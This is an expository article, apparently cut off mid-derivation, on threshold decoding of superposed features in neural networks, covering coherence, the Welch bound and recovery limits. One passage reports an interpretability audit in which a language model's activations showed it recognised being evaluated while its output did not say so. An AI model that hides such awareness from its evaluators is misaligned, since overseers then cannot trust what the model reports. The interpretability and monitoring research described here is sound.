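# Sparse superposition codes and threshold decoding of features in neural networks

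## What does it mean to read features off an activation vector with a threshold?

A sparse superposition code stores a set of items as a single vector. Each item on a long list has its own vector, and the code for a set is the sum of its members' vectors. The code is sparse because each sum includes only a few of the listed items. The name comes from communication theory, where Barron and Joseph (2010), in *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size*, devised codes in which the choice of vectors to add carries the message. Many researchers who study the insides of neural networks think that the networks hold information in much the same form. If so, an obvious way to read it back is threshold decoding, which compares the stored vector with each item's vector and counts the item as present when the match is strong enough. This is about the simplest possible decoder, and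 whether it works depends mainly on how many items are on the list, how many go into one sum, and how many dimensions the vectors have.

### Features as directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron. That list is the activation vector, h, and the count of numbers in it, d, is the layer's width. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes, describe h in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the layer represents, such as "the text is in French". The usual assumption is that each feature has a direction in the d-dimensional space of activation vectors, and that the layer adds this direction to h whenever the feature is active. Number the features from 1 to n, write wᵢ for the direction of feature i, and write xᵢ for its strength, which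 is zero when the feature is absent. Then

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ = Wx,

where the dictionary W is the d × n matrix that has the feature directions as its columns. On any one input most entries of x are zero. The number of nonzero entries is the sparsity level, k, and the features they belong to form the support. In the simplest version features are either on or off, so each xᵢ is 1 or 0.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption as the linear representation hypothesis, with "approximately equal" in place of the equals sign. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the assumption requires only the step from x to h to be linear, so a feature can still depend on the input in a very complicated way.

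In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested whether activation vectors add by running pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together through an image network. The vectors for the elephant and the ball added up to roughly the vector for the combined picture. Over ten further examples, the match beat a baseline by much more than chance would explain (p < 10⁻⁵), whereas adding the raw pixels produced no such effect (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples are weak evidence for a general law, but they do show that the network produces the additivity, since the pictures themselves do not have it.

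In h = Wx, the number of features n can exceed the dimension d. But a d-dimensional space has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so when n is greater than d, some feature directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. Interference stays low as long as few features are active at once, because an absent feature adds nothing to h.

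Superposition also makes some neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features. A neuron is one coordinate of h, so its activation is a sum of the feature strengths weighted by one row of W. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses a pigeonhole argument to explain why neurons become polysemantic. If each feature had its own neuron, the layer would run out of neurons after d features, and feature d + 1 would have to share one. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes two features that sit on separate neurons and rotates both directions by 45°. Each neuron then responds to both features, yet the directions are still perpendicular and do not interfere. A polysemantic neuron is therefore poor evidence of superposition, and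 the inner products between feature directions are a better test.

Researchers disagree about how much superposition real networks contain. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image network InceptionV1, responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for that network, and blames its architecture and the weak tools of the time. After ordinary architectural improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons in language models contribute to the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These results are evidence about how often the decoding problem arises in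 trained networks, but they don't change the problem itself, which assumes a dictionary with n greater than d.

### The decoder, step by step

Suppose we know the dictionary W and have an activation vector h in front of us. We want to know which features are active. Take the inner product of h with the direction of feature i, that is, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Call this number the score sᵢ. Doing it for all n features at once is the matrix product Wᵀh. Since h is itself a sum of feature directions, the score splits in two:

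sᵢ = ⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ.

The term with xᵢ is the signal, which equals the strength of feature i if the directions have length 1. The sum is the interference, the part of the score that comes from other active features. It therefore has k terms when feature i is absent and k − 1 when it is present, regardless of the dictionary's size.

Threshold decoding counts feature i as active exactly when its score sᵢ exceeds a chosen threshold τ. Suppose features are either on or off, directions have length 1, and two other features are active whose directions have inner products of 0.10 and −0.05 with wᵢ. The interference is then 0.05, so feature i scores 1.05 if it is present and 0.05 if it is absent, and a threshold of 0.5 gets both cases right. In general, an absent feature causes a false alarm if its interference exceeds τ, and an active feature is missed if negative interference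 lowers its score from 1 to τ or below. Raising the threshold makes false alarms less likely and misses more likely.

The same test has a form that looks more like a neural network. The function ReLU, the most familiar nonlinearity in such networks, returns a number unchanged if it is positive and returns zero otherwise. Consider

ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where b is a list of n constants, the bias. Set every entry of b to −τ. Entry i of the result is then ReLU(sᵢ − τ), which is positive exactly when sᵢ > τ. So the nonzero entries of the output are the features that pass the threshold.

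This expression is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, who trained small networks to compress a sparse vector x into fewer dimensions as h = Wx and rebuild it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). They trained W and b together, allowing each feature its own bias, to keep the squared error in the rebuilt strengths small rather than to list the active features correctly. ReLU already removes negative interference on absent features. A negative bias helps by pushing small positive interference below zero, so that ReLU removes it too.

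Threshold decoding is crude, but it matters because a neuron in the next layer typically works the same way. The neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of h, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinearity. The features a threshold can read are therefore a fair guide to what the network itself can pick up in one step. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder, which researchers train to find features in language models, has the same form.

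The ReLU output indicates whether a feature is active but distorts its value. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged so that the overlap between any two directions has magnitude 1/7. Six features are active. Their overlaps with an inactive feature can raise its score to at most 6/7, and in this example every active feature scores higher, so a threshold of 6/7 identifies the right six. This would not work for every set of six. Subtracting 6/7 also makes the remaining scores too small, so they must be multiplied by about 7/3 to bring them back near 1.

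### Two codes small enough to check by hand

Suppose two features share a single dimension, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and their scores are h and −h. If only feature 1 is active, the scores are 1 and −1. If only feature 2 is active, they are −1 and 1. If neither is active, both are 0. A threshold of 0 decodes all three cases correctly, and ReLU with no bias also returns the correct strengths. The decoder fails only when both features are active, because then h = 1 − 1 = 0 and it detects neither.

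How bad is that? The usual measure is R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The decoder errs with probability p², and the squared error is then 1. An on/off feature has variance p(1 − p). As Shi and colleagues work out, this gives

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This value is about 0.947 at p = 0.05 and 0.990 at p = 0.01. The code comes closer to storing two features perfectly in one dimension as the features become rarer.

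A linear decoder, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant, does not get this benefit. Its best estimate of x₁ is p + h/2. This gives p − 1/2 instead of 0 when feature 2 fires alone, and p + 1/2 instead of 1 when feature 1 fires alone. As p falls, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to the feature's variance, so R² stays at 1/2 for every p. The ReLU decoder has a higher R² when p is below 1/3. A linear probe, which is a linear readout fitted to activation vectors, may therefore explain only half the variance of a feature that a nonlinear decoder would read almost perfectly.

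One could also keep only feature 1 and always read feature 2 as 0. The expected squared error over both features is then p, compared with 2p² when they share the dimension. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.05 and 0.005. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below 1/2.

The other case has three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart. Any two of them have inner product −1/2. All three add up to zero, so any two add up to the negative of the third. With on/off features and a threshold of 1/4, the scores are as follows.

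| Active features | h | Scores of features 1, 2, 3 | Features above τ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | none |
| 1 | w₁ | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | −w₃ | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1 and 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | none |

When one feature is active, ReLU without a bias recovers it exactly, at any strength, because all the interference is negative. When two are active, thresholding still identifies the right pair, though their scores drop to 1/2. When all three are active, they cancel and the activation vector h is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. In the one-dimensional example, by contrast, h kept most of the information, but the linear decoder could not recover it.

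Ivanitskiy and colleagues interpret the triangle in terms of colour, with the three directions standing for red, green and blue. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) then has the same vector as a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3), because the salmon is the dark red plus 2/3 of each colour, and equal amounts of all three cancel out. If we allow only colours that mix at most two of the three, each vector stands for one colour, but salmon and white are no longer available. Sparsity likewise rules out inputs that would otherwise collide in larger codes.

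### Naming features, measuring them, and finding them

In the row for two active features, the decoder identifies the correct features but reports half their strength. People use the word "recover" for identifying the active features, for estimating their strengths, and for a third task in which the directions themselves are unknown, so it helps to distinguish the three.

Support recovery means identifying exactly which features are active, while value recovery means finding their strengths as well. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, stress that the two behave very differently once n exceeds d. A linear readout can then never recover all the values exactly. To return every single-feature input unchanged, the readout and the dictionary would together have to act as the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n. But everything passes through the d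 numbers in h, so the combined matrix has rank at most d. Support recovery only requires each score to fall on the correct side of the threshold, so it can be exact even when every score is somewhat off.

An interpretability researcher wants the support to monitor a network, such as by checking whether the feature for some kind of harmful content is active on a text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes similar work that reads single neurons instead of feature directions. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

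A researcher needs the strengths of the active features, as well as their names, to rebuild h from them or to turn a feature up or down by a known amount. Running the rest of the network on the rebuilt vector shows whether the behaviour survives. If the active directions are linearly independent, as w₁ and w₂ are in the triangle, a researcher who knows the support can find the strengths by solving an ordinary system of linear equations. In the triangle, the solution is x₁ = x₂ = 1, which restores the missing half.

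Both tasks take W as given, but in a trained network W is unknown. Learning it from a large sample of activation vectors is a harder problem, usually called dictionary learning. It matters because researchers cannot monitor a feature they have not identified. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of features would let researchers rule out whole classes of behaviour, including dangers nobody had thought to test for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that translated activation vectors of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 into text before its release. In some cases, the activations indicated that the model was being evaluated, but its output did not mention this. The method does not use a dictionary of directions, but the finding gives some support to the concern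 about unmonitored features, because it shows that activation vectors can hold safety-relevant information that is missing from the output.

Success at any of these tasks does not show that the network uses the feature. Reading a feature from h establishes that the information is accessible there, but Shi and colleagues treat whether the feature plays a causal role as a separate question, which has to be tested by intervening on the feature and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

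### The running example

From here on, we assume the dictionary is known unless stated otherwise, and the aim is support recovery. We will reuse one example, a layer of width d = 1,024 that represents n = 16,384 features, or sixteen per dimension. The feature directions are random unit vectors, and active features have strength 1. Decoding succeeds if the threshold classifies every feature correctly on at least 90% of inputs.

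If 16 features are active, there are roughly 10⁵⁴ possible sets of that size, and the decoder has to identify the right one from the 1,024 numbers in the activation vector. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical size of interference for random directions as √(k/d), which here is √(16/1,024) = 1/8. The 16 active features therefore have scores around 1 and the other 16,368 have scores around 0, with a typical error of about 1/8.

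Classifying any one feature is easy, but classifying all 16,384 correctly at once is hard. A rule that classified each feature correctly 99.99% of the time would still average between one and two mistakes per input. If mistakes were independent across features, classifying every feature correctly on 90% of inputs would require an error rate of at most about 1 in 155,000 per feature.

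## How close to orthogonal can more directions than dimensions be?

Since some feature directions must overlap once n exceeds d, a good dictionary keeps the overlaps small. The usual measure of how far a dictionary falls short is its coherence, the largest overlap between any two of its directions. For directions of length 1, this is

μ = max |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| over all pairs i ≠ j.

The coherence μ is the cosine of the smallest angle between the lines on which the directions lie (*Conic Frames, Cosine Measure, and Gaussian Frames*, 2026). Perpendicular directions have μ = 0, and a dictionary that contains the same direction twice has μ = 1. The three directions at 120° have μ = 1/2, because lines extend both ways and the lines through these directions therefore meet at 60°.

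Coherence is a conservative measure for on/off features because it uses the absolute value of each overlap. The two opposite directions that shared one dimension have μ = 1, yet thresholding usually decodes them correctly. This exception does not extend to large dictionaries, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can avoid positive overlaps, and the running example has 16d.

### The Welch bound

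In 1974 L. R. Welch, an engineer who wanted signals for many channels to interfere as little as possible, derived a lower limit on coherence. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) gives a short proof that uses only the rank and trace of one matrix.

That matrix is G = WᵀW, whose entry in row i and column j is the overlap ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its trace, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, is n. Since W has only d rows, G has rank at most d. At most d of its eigenvalues are therefore nonzero, and these are all positive and sum to n.

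Now consider the squares. The squared entries of G add up to the same total as its squared eigenvalues. When d numbers sum to n, their squares sum to at least n²/d, with the minimum when every number equals n/d. The diagonal of G accounts for n of this total, so the squared overlaps between different directions add up to at least n²/d − n = n(n − d)/d. There are n(n − 1) such entries, counting each pair twice, and their average square is therefore at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest square cannot be below the average, which gives the Welch bound:

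μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

For the triangle, the right-hand side is √(1/4) = 1/2, so no three directions in a plane do better.

The bound rises quickly with n and then levels off. At d = 1,024, adding one direction beyond the first 1,024 forces a coherence of only about 0.001. With 2,048 directions the bound is 0.022, and with the 16,384 of the running example it is 0.0303. It never exceeds 1/√d, which is 1/32 or about 0.031, however large n becomes. Having many more features than dimensions therefore forces overlaps of roughly 1/√d, and the bound already reaches about 70% of that value at n = 2d.

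The levelling off is partly a weakness of the bound. As the number of directions grows in a fixed number of dimensions, they must crowd together and push μ towards 1. Welch also derived higher-order bounds, from higher powers of the overlaps, that capture some of this crowding, but Datta and colleagues note that they are informative only for very large n. The second bound requires more than d(d + 1)/2 directions, or 524,800 at d = 1,024. For ten million directions it gives about 0.037, compared with 0.031 from the first.

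### Dictionaries that reach the bound

The proof contains two inequalities. The first is an equality when all d eigenvalues equal n/d, which means that WWᵀ = (n/d)I, where I is the identity matrix. A dictionary of unit vectors with this property is called a tight frame. The squared scores of any vector h then add up to (n/d)‖h‖², so the dictionary covers all directions evenly. The second inequality, between the largest square and the average, is an equality only if all overlaps have the same size. A tight frame that also meets this condition is called an equiangular tight frame, and only such frames reach the Welch bound.

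Five directions in a plane that point to the corners of a regular pentagon form a tight frame, as Shi and colleagues show. Their mean squared overlap is 0.375, the minimum for five directions in a plane. But neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and non-neighbouring ones by −0.81, so the coherence is 0.81, well above the Welch bound of 0.61.

Equiangular tight frames are rare. Strohmer and Heath, in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, show that with real numbers they require n ≤ d(d + 1)/2, which rules out the pentagon. Many sizes within this limit have none either. For five directions in three dimensions, the Welch bound is 1/√6 ≈ 0.41, but the best arrangement has μ = 1/√5 ≈ 0.45.

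No equiangular tight frame exists at the running example's size either, with 16,384 directions in 1,024 dimensions. If one did, we could write its Gram matrix as G = I + μS, where S has zeros on its diagonal and ±1 everywhere else. Tightness gives G² = (n/d)G = 16G, so the off-diagonal entries of S² would equal ±14/μ, or about ±462.7. This is impossible because S contains only whole numbers, so S² must as well.

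Even so, a dictionary of this size can come very close to the bound. The 1,024 coordinate directions form an orthonormal basis, meaning d perpendicular directions of length 1. A second orthonormal basis can be built from directions whose entries are all 1/32 or −1/32. Each direction in one basis then overlaps each direction in the other by exactly 1/32 in size. Mathematicians call such bases mutually unbiased. A d-dimensional space holds at most d/2 + 1 of them, and *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (Abdukhalikov, Bannai and Suda, 2008) describes how the Kerdock codes, a family of error-correcting codes, yield the full number when d is a power of 4 and at least 16. Since 1,024 = 4⁵, there are 513 such bases at this width. Sixteen of them provide the 16,384 directions, with μ = 1/32 ≈ 0.0313 against a bound of 0.0303. All 513 would provide 525,312 directions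 at the same coherence.

Widths like 1,024 are exceptional. Boykin, Sitharam and colleagues report in *Real Mutually Unbiased Bases* that most dimensions have either no pair of real mutually unbiased bases or at most two or three such bases in total. Twice that width, 2,048, is one of these dimensions.

### Random directions

Nobody designs the feature directions of a trained network, so random directions are a more natural baseline. If wᵢ is a fixed unit vector and wⱼ is a unit vector drawn uniformly at random, their overlap has the same distribution as the first coordinate of wⱼ. The squares of wⱼ's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same mean, so the mean squared overlap is exactly 1/d. For large d, the overlap is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues instead fill W with independent standard normal entries. Each column then has length near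 √d, and its inner product with any fixed unit vector is exactly standard normal.

The standard deviation in the running example is 1/32, so a typical random pair overlaps about as little as the Welch bound allows for the worst pair. The mean squared overlap is only about 7% above its minimum. The largest overlap is much bigger, because 16,384 directions form about 134 million pairs and some of them will be unlucky. The probability that a given pair overlaps by more than t is at most 2e^(−dt²/2). Adding this up over fewer than n²/2 pairs gives a probability of at most n²e^(−dt²/2) that any pair does. The expression equals 1 at

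t = 2√(ln n / d)

and falls fast beyond that point. If t is 10% larger, it is already below 2%. The largest overlap among n random directions is therefore about 2√(ln n / d), which in the running example is 2√(9.70/1,024) ≈ 0.19. The estimate is slightly high. Using the actual tail of the distribution instead of the exponential bound brings it down to about 0.18. Either way, the worst random pair overlaps about six times as much as the Welch bound requires.

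The same calculation shows how many directions fit if we tolerate overlaps up to some fixed ε. If n is below e^(dε²/4), the probability that some pair overlaps by more than ε is less than 1, so at least one set of n directions keeps every overlap within ε. This guaranteed number grows exponentially with d, so doubling d squares it. The idea goes back to a 1984 lemma by Johnson and Lindenstrauss, which states that any n points fit into a number of dimensions proportional to ln n / ε² with all distances nearly unchanged. Applied to n perpendicular unit vectors and the origin, the lemma gives n nearly perpendicular directions.

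"Exponentially many" can mislead at realistic widths, because the exponent contains ε² and so shrinks quickly as the tolerance tightens. For d = 1,024, the formula guarantees about 10 billion directions at ε = 0.3, about 28,000 at ε = 0.2, and only 12 at ε = 0.1. Far more exist at ε = 0.1, since 1,024 directions can be exactly perpendicular and the mutually unbiased bases give half a million at an even smaller tolerance. The random argument is useful only when the tolerance is several times 1/√d.

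### Readouts that use other directions

The score of a feature uses the feature's own direction, but a linear readout could instead take the dot product of h with any vector vᵢ. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call vᵢ the probe vector and show that the choice can matter a great deal. Take two features with directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, which overlap by 0.71. The probe (1, −1) returns 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, and the probe (0, √2) does the reverse. Both features can be read perfectly despite their large overlap, because a linear readout needs the overlap to be small between each feature's probe and the other features' directions, not between the feature directions themselves.

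Even with this freedom, the Welch bound still holds when n exceeds d. Let M = VᵀW, where the columns of V are the probe vectors, so Mᵢⱼ is the response of probe i to feature j. We scale each probe to unit gain, so that it returns 1 when its own feature is active alone with strength 1. Then M has trace n and rank at most d, like G, but it may not be symmetric, so the proof uses singular values instead of eigenvalues. The trace is at most the sum of the singular values, at most d of these are nonzero, and their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries of M. The squared entries therefore total at least n²/d. Borobia and colleagues use this to prove that the mean squared interference between different features is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)) for every linear readout with unit gain.

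Without the scaling condition, the floor would not hold, because shortening the probes reduces the interference. Borobia and colleagues give an example with the three directions at 120°, where each probe is the feature's own direction, shrunk to a gain of 1/10 or 1/20. The largest interference is then 1/20, far below the Welch bound of 1/2. But the signals have shrunk too, and scaling the probes back to unit gain restores an interference of exactly 1/2. Shrinking the probes doesn't help a threshold decoder, since the threshold has to come down by the same factor as the signal.

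The condition also explains how free probes can have a lower squared error without detecting features any better. Shi and colleagues compare the squared error of two linear readouts on uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance. For a tight frame, the best free readout has an error n/d times smaller than a readout with the feature directions themselves, which is a factor of 16 for a tight frame of the running example's size. But the best probe for each feature in a tight frame is the feature's own direction multiplied by d/n, so it produces the old scores divided by 16. Smaller scores add less interference to the estimates, which lowers the squared error, but exactly the same features pass a threshold that is also divided by 16.

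Free probes can help when a dictionary is uneven. The best unit-gain probe for feature i has a total squared interference of 1/ℓᵢ − 1 from the other features, where ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ is the feature's leverage. Leverage is 1 for a direction that is not a linear combination of the others, and it is smaller where directions are close together. The leverages sum to d, and Borobia and colleagues show that a dictionary reaches the floor exactly when they are all equal.

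Random dictionaries almost satisfy this condition. Borobia and colleagues generated seven, with 4.5 to 85.3 features per dimension. With the best probes, the mean squared interference was at most 0.05% above the floor. So a trained dictionary that comes close to the floor is not evidence that training found a clever arrangement. In the running example, switching from the feature directions to the best probes would lower the mean squared interference by only about 6%.

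### Why small overlaps are not enough

The average overlap between directions can be low even when a few pairs overlap heavily. Borobia and colleagues construct an extreme case by repeating one orthonormal basis. Sixteen copies of the basis give 16,384 directions in 1,024 dimensions. Each direction is perpendicular to 16,368 others and identical to the remaining 15. The copies form a tight frame, so their mean-square overlap is exactly at the floor. But when one of sixteen identical directions appears in h, no decoder can determine which of the sixteen features is active.

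| 16,384 directions in 1,024 dimensions | Root-mean-square overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen copies of one basis | 0.0303 | 1 |
| Random directions | 0.0313 | about 0.19 |
| Sixteen mutually unbiased bases | 0.0303 | 0.0313 |
| Welch bound | 0.0303 | 0.0303 |

The copies and the mutually unbiased bases have the same average because the squared overlaps of each direction add up to 15 in both. Each direction has 15 overlaps equal to 1 in the copies, and 15,360 overlaps equal to ±1/32 in the mutually unbiased bases. Coherence distinguishes the two, so it is the more useful measure for a decoder that has to get every feature right.

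Coherence μ is the largest overlap between any two directions, but interference adds up over all the active features. The triangle reaches the Welch bound, yet its three directions still add up to zero. In larger codes, many small overlaps with the same sign can produce a large interference. With k active features of strength 1, the interference on an absent feature can be as large as kμ.

The mutually unbiased bases can reach this limit. Each feature in the second basis has a direction with entries of ±1/32. If one of these features is absent and 32 coordinate features are active at positions where its entries are positive, the absent feature scores 32 × 1/32 = 1. The active features are perpendicular to one another, so they also score 1, and no threshold can separate them from the absent one. If the 32 active features are instead chosen at random from the whole dictionary, positive and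 negative overlaps largely cancel, and the typical interference is only about √(32/1,024) ≈ 0.18.

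## How many active features can a threshold always recover?

Under a worst-case guarantee, the decoder correctly identifies every set of at most k active features. The 32 coordinate features that made decoding fail for the mutually unbiased bases are a rare choice among all sets of that size, but the guarantee must cover them too. It therefore depends on the most interference that any k features can produce together.

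### The guarantee from coherence

For on/off features with directions of length 1, coherence gives such a guarantee almost at once. The interference on an absent feature is at most kμ. In the same way, the other k − 1 active features can lower an active feature's score from 1 to 1 − (k − 1)μ at worst. A threshold can separate the two cases if

kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ, or equivalently k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The value halfway between the two limits is (1 + μ)/2. It does not depend on k, so one threshold works for every k in this range, and the decoder does not need the number of active features as an input. Borobia and colleagues set the threshold at 1/2 instead, which requires kμ < 1/2 and gives almost the same range. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018) shows that a coherence of at most 1/(2k) is also enough for a decoder that keeps the k highest scores rather than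 using a threshold, but that decoder needs k as an input.

By the Welch bound, the coherence cannot be much below 1/√d once n is several times d, so this argument guarantees recovery only up to about k = √d/2 active features. Guaranteeing recovery of twice as many requires about four times the width.

In the running example, no dictionary reaches the Welch bound, which would guarantee recovery of up to k = 17 active features. The sixteen mutually unbiased bases have μ = 1/32, which guarantees recovery up to k = 16. Random directions have μ ≈ 0.18, so the guarantee covers only three active features. With three, an absent feature scores at most 0.54 and an active one at least 0.64, so a threshold between these values separates them. With four, an absent feature could score as high as 0.72 and an active one as low as 0.46, so these bounds no longer guarantee recovery.

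### The exact criterion

The coherence argument is pessimistic because it treats every overlap as if it were as large as the largest one, and as if it could have whichever sign does more harm. Ivanitskiy and colleagues replace it with a criterion that uses the actual overlaps. For each feature i, let Pᵢ(k) be the sum of its k largest positive overlaps with other features. This is the highest score feature i can have while absent. Let Nᵢ(k − 1) be the sum of the sizes of its k − 1 most negative overlaps, which is the most that other features can take away from its score while it is active. If a feature has too few overlaps of one sign, the missing terms count as zero. Thresholds that recover every set of at most k features exist if and only if

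Pᵢ(k) + Nᵢ(k − 1) < ‖wᵢ‖² for every feature i.

If the inequality fails for some feature, that feature scores at least as high on some input that lacks it as on some input that contains it, so no threshold can classify both correctly. If the inequality holds for every feature, the bias bᵢ = −Pᵢ(k) works. Adding this bias makes every absent feature's score zero or negative, so ReLU returns zero, and leaves every active feature's score positive.

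This bias gives each feature its own threshold, τᵢ = Pᵢ(k). A single threshold for the whole dictionary requires a slightly stronger condition, because the highest score of any absent feature must stay below the lowest score of any active feature.

The criterion is easy to check by computing all the overlaps, sorting each feature's list and adding up the entries at the ends. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, has a comparable condition, the null space property, but it is hard to verify for a given dictionary.

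The triangle shows how much the signs can matter. All its overlaps are −1/2, so Pᵢ(k) = 0 and Nᵢ(k − 1) = (k − 1)/2. The sum is below 1 for k = 2 and reaches 1 for k = 3, so the criterion guarantees recovery of up to two active features, the same number that thresholding recovered in the worked example. The coherence guarantee covers only one.

For random directions the gain is small. In the running example, the four largest positive overlaps of a typical feature add up to about 0.46 and its three most negative ones to about 0.35 in size, for a total of 0.81. The chance that this total reaches 1 for even one of the 16,384 features is at most about 2%. With k = 5 the typical total is already 1.03. The exact limit is therefore four active features, one more than coherence guarantees. Recovering four safely requires a separate threshold for each feature. With a single threshold, it is unclear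 whether four can always be recovered, because the highest absent score and the lowest active score in the whole dictionary are both near 0.56.

A simpler test ignores the signs of the overlaps. It uses the cumulative coherence, or Babel function, which Tropp introduced in *Greed is Good* (2004). Its value μ₁(k) is the largest sum of absolute overlaps between any one feature and k others. Let k′ be the largest k for which μ₁(k − 1) is below 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the true limit lies between k′/2, rounded down, and k′. The triangle is at the upper end because its overlaps all have the same sign, so they cannot both raise the scores of absent features and lower the scores of active ones. Random directions are at the lower end because their large overlaps are split about evenly between positive and negative. In the running example, k′ is 8 and the true limit is 4.

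The Babel function also appears in a guarantee for ℓ₁ minimisation, a standard method in sparse optimisation. According to *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), ℓ₁ minimisation recovers every vector with at most k nonzero entries if μ₁(k) + μ₁(k − 1) < 1. For unit directions, this condition is the criterion above with the signs removed, so thresholding is also safe for any dictionary that meets it.

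### Random dictionaries and equiangular frames

Ivanitskiy and colleagues apply the criterion to two families of dictionaries. The first theorem concerns a dictionary whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, with n ≥ d ≥ 100. With probability at least 90%,

½√(d / ln(40n²)) ≤ k′ ≤ (3/2)√(5d),

where the left side is rounded down and the right side up. Since the true limit is at least about half of k′, thresholding always works for k up to order √(d/log n). At the running example's size the bounds are 3 and 108, so they locate the actual value of 8 only roughly. The lower bound has the better growth rate. When k is small compared with n, the k largest overlaps of a typical feature are each about √(2 ln(n/k)/d), so their sum reaches 1 when k is of order √(d/log n).

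An equiangular tight frame avoids the logarithm. If it has more than d + 1 directions, then k′ is 1/μ rounded up, and the true limit is k′/2 rounded down. The elementary coherence argument guarantees this same number.

The hard part of the proof is to show that the signs of the overlaps cannot improve on the coherence guarantee. All overlaps have the same size, so a frame could exceed the guarantee only if every feature were lopsided, meaning that its overlaps had nearly all the same sign, as in the triangle. Replacing some directions wⱼ by −wⱼ can make all of one feature's overlaps positive. Each of the other features then has the same fixed number of negative overlaps, which is too far from both zero and n − 1 for another feature to have been lopsided as well. Ivanitskiy and colleagues conclude that at most one feature can be lopsided. The others have enough overlaps of each sign to produce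 the worst case.

In a frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions, every overlap between two different directions is 1/7 or −1/7, so the guarantee requires k < 4. With three active features, an absent feature scores at most 3/7 and an active one at least 5/7. With four, an absent feature that overlaps positively with all of them scores 4/7. An active feature that overlaps negatively with the other three also scores 4/7, so no threshold can always separate active features from absent ones.

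Yet in this same frame, decoding with a threshold of 6/7 correctly identified six active features. With six active features, that threshold never causes a false alarm, so the only possible error is a miss. An active feature scores 1 plus five terms of ±1/7. With three positive terms it scores 8/7 and is detected, but with only two it scores exactly 6/7 and is missed. So the decoder succeeds exactly when every active feature overlaps positively with at least three of the other five.

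Few sets satisfy this condition. The directions in this frame add up to zero, so each feature has 21 positive and 28 negative overlaps. If the signs were independent draws in that proportion, about 2% of all sets of six would qualify. The example shows that recovery can succeed at twice the guaranteed sparsity level, but it is an unusually favourable case.

### Linear rules that use other directions

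The limits so far apply to scores taken along each feature's own direction. A different probe vector can do much better when the dictionary is badly arranged. In an extreme construction, Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular feature directions and add the same long vector to all of them. The directions then almost coincide, so coherence is close to 1 and guarantees nothing. They also add a second long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. Because the two added vectors hardly interact, every feature can still be read with its probe. This construction needs long vectors. If all probes and feature directions have length close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each probe must lie close to its own feature's direction.

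For a given dictionary, Borobia and colleagues compute the exact limit for each feature over all linear rules with a threshold. For a feature i and a sparsity level s, the activation vectors with at most s active features fall into two groups, those in which feature i is active and those in which it is not. A linear rule can separate the groups with a flat boundary exactly when no weighted average of vectors from one group equals a weighted average of vectors from the other.

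A coincidence of this kind amounts to a way of building feature i's direction out of the others,

wᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼwⱼ, with every zⱼ between −1 and 1.

Move the terms with negative coefficients to the left. The left side is now wᵢ plus some other directions, which is an average of inputs that contain feature i. The right side is an average of inputs that do not. Each side is possible at sparsity level s if its coefficients add up to at most s, because any list of strengths between 0 and 1 with total at most s is an average of on/off lists with at most s ones. The feature's limit therefore depends on the cheapest such combination:

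κᵢ = the minimum over z of max(sum of positive zⱼ, 1 + sum of |zⱼ| over negative zⱼ).

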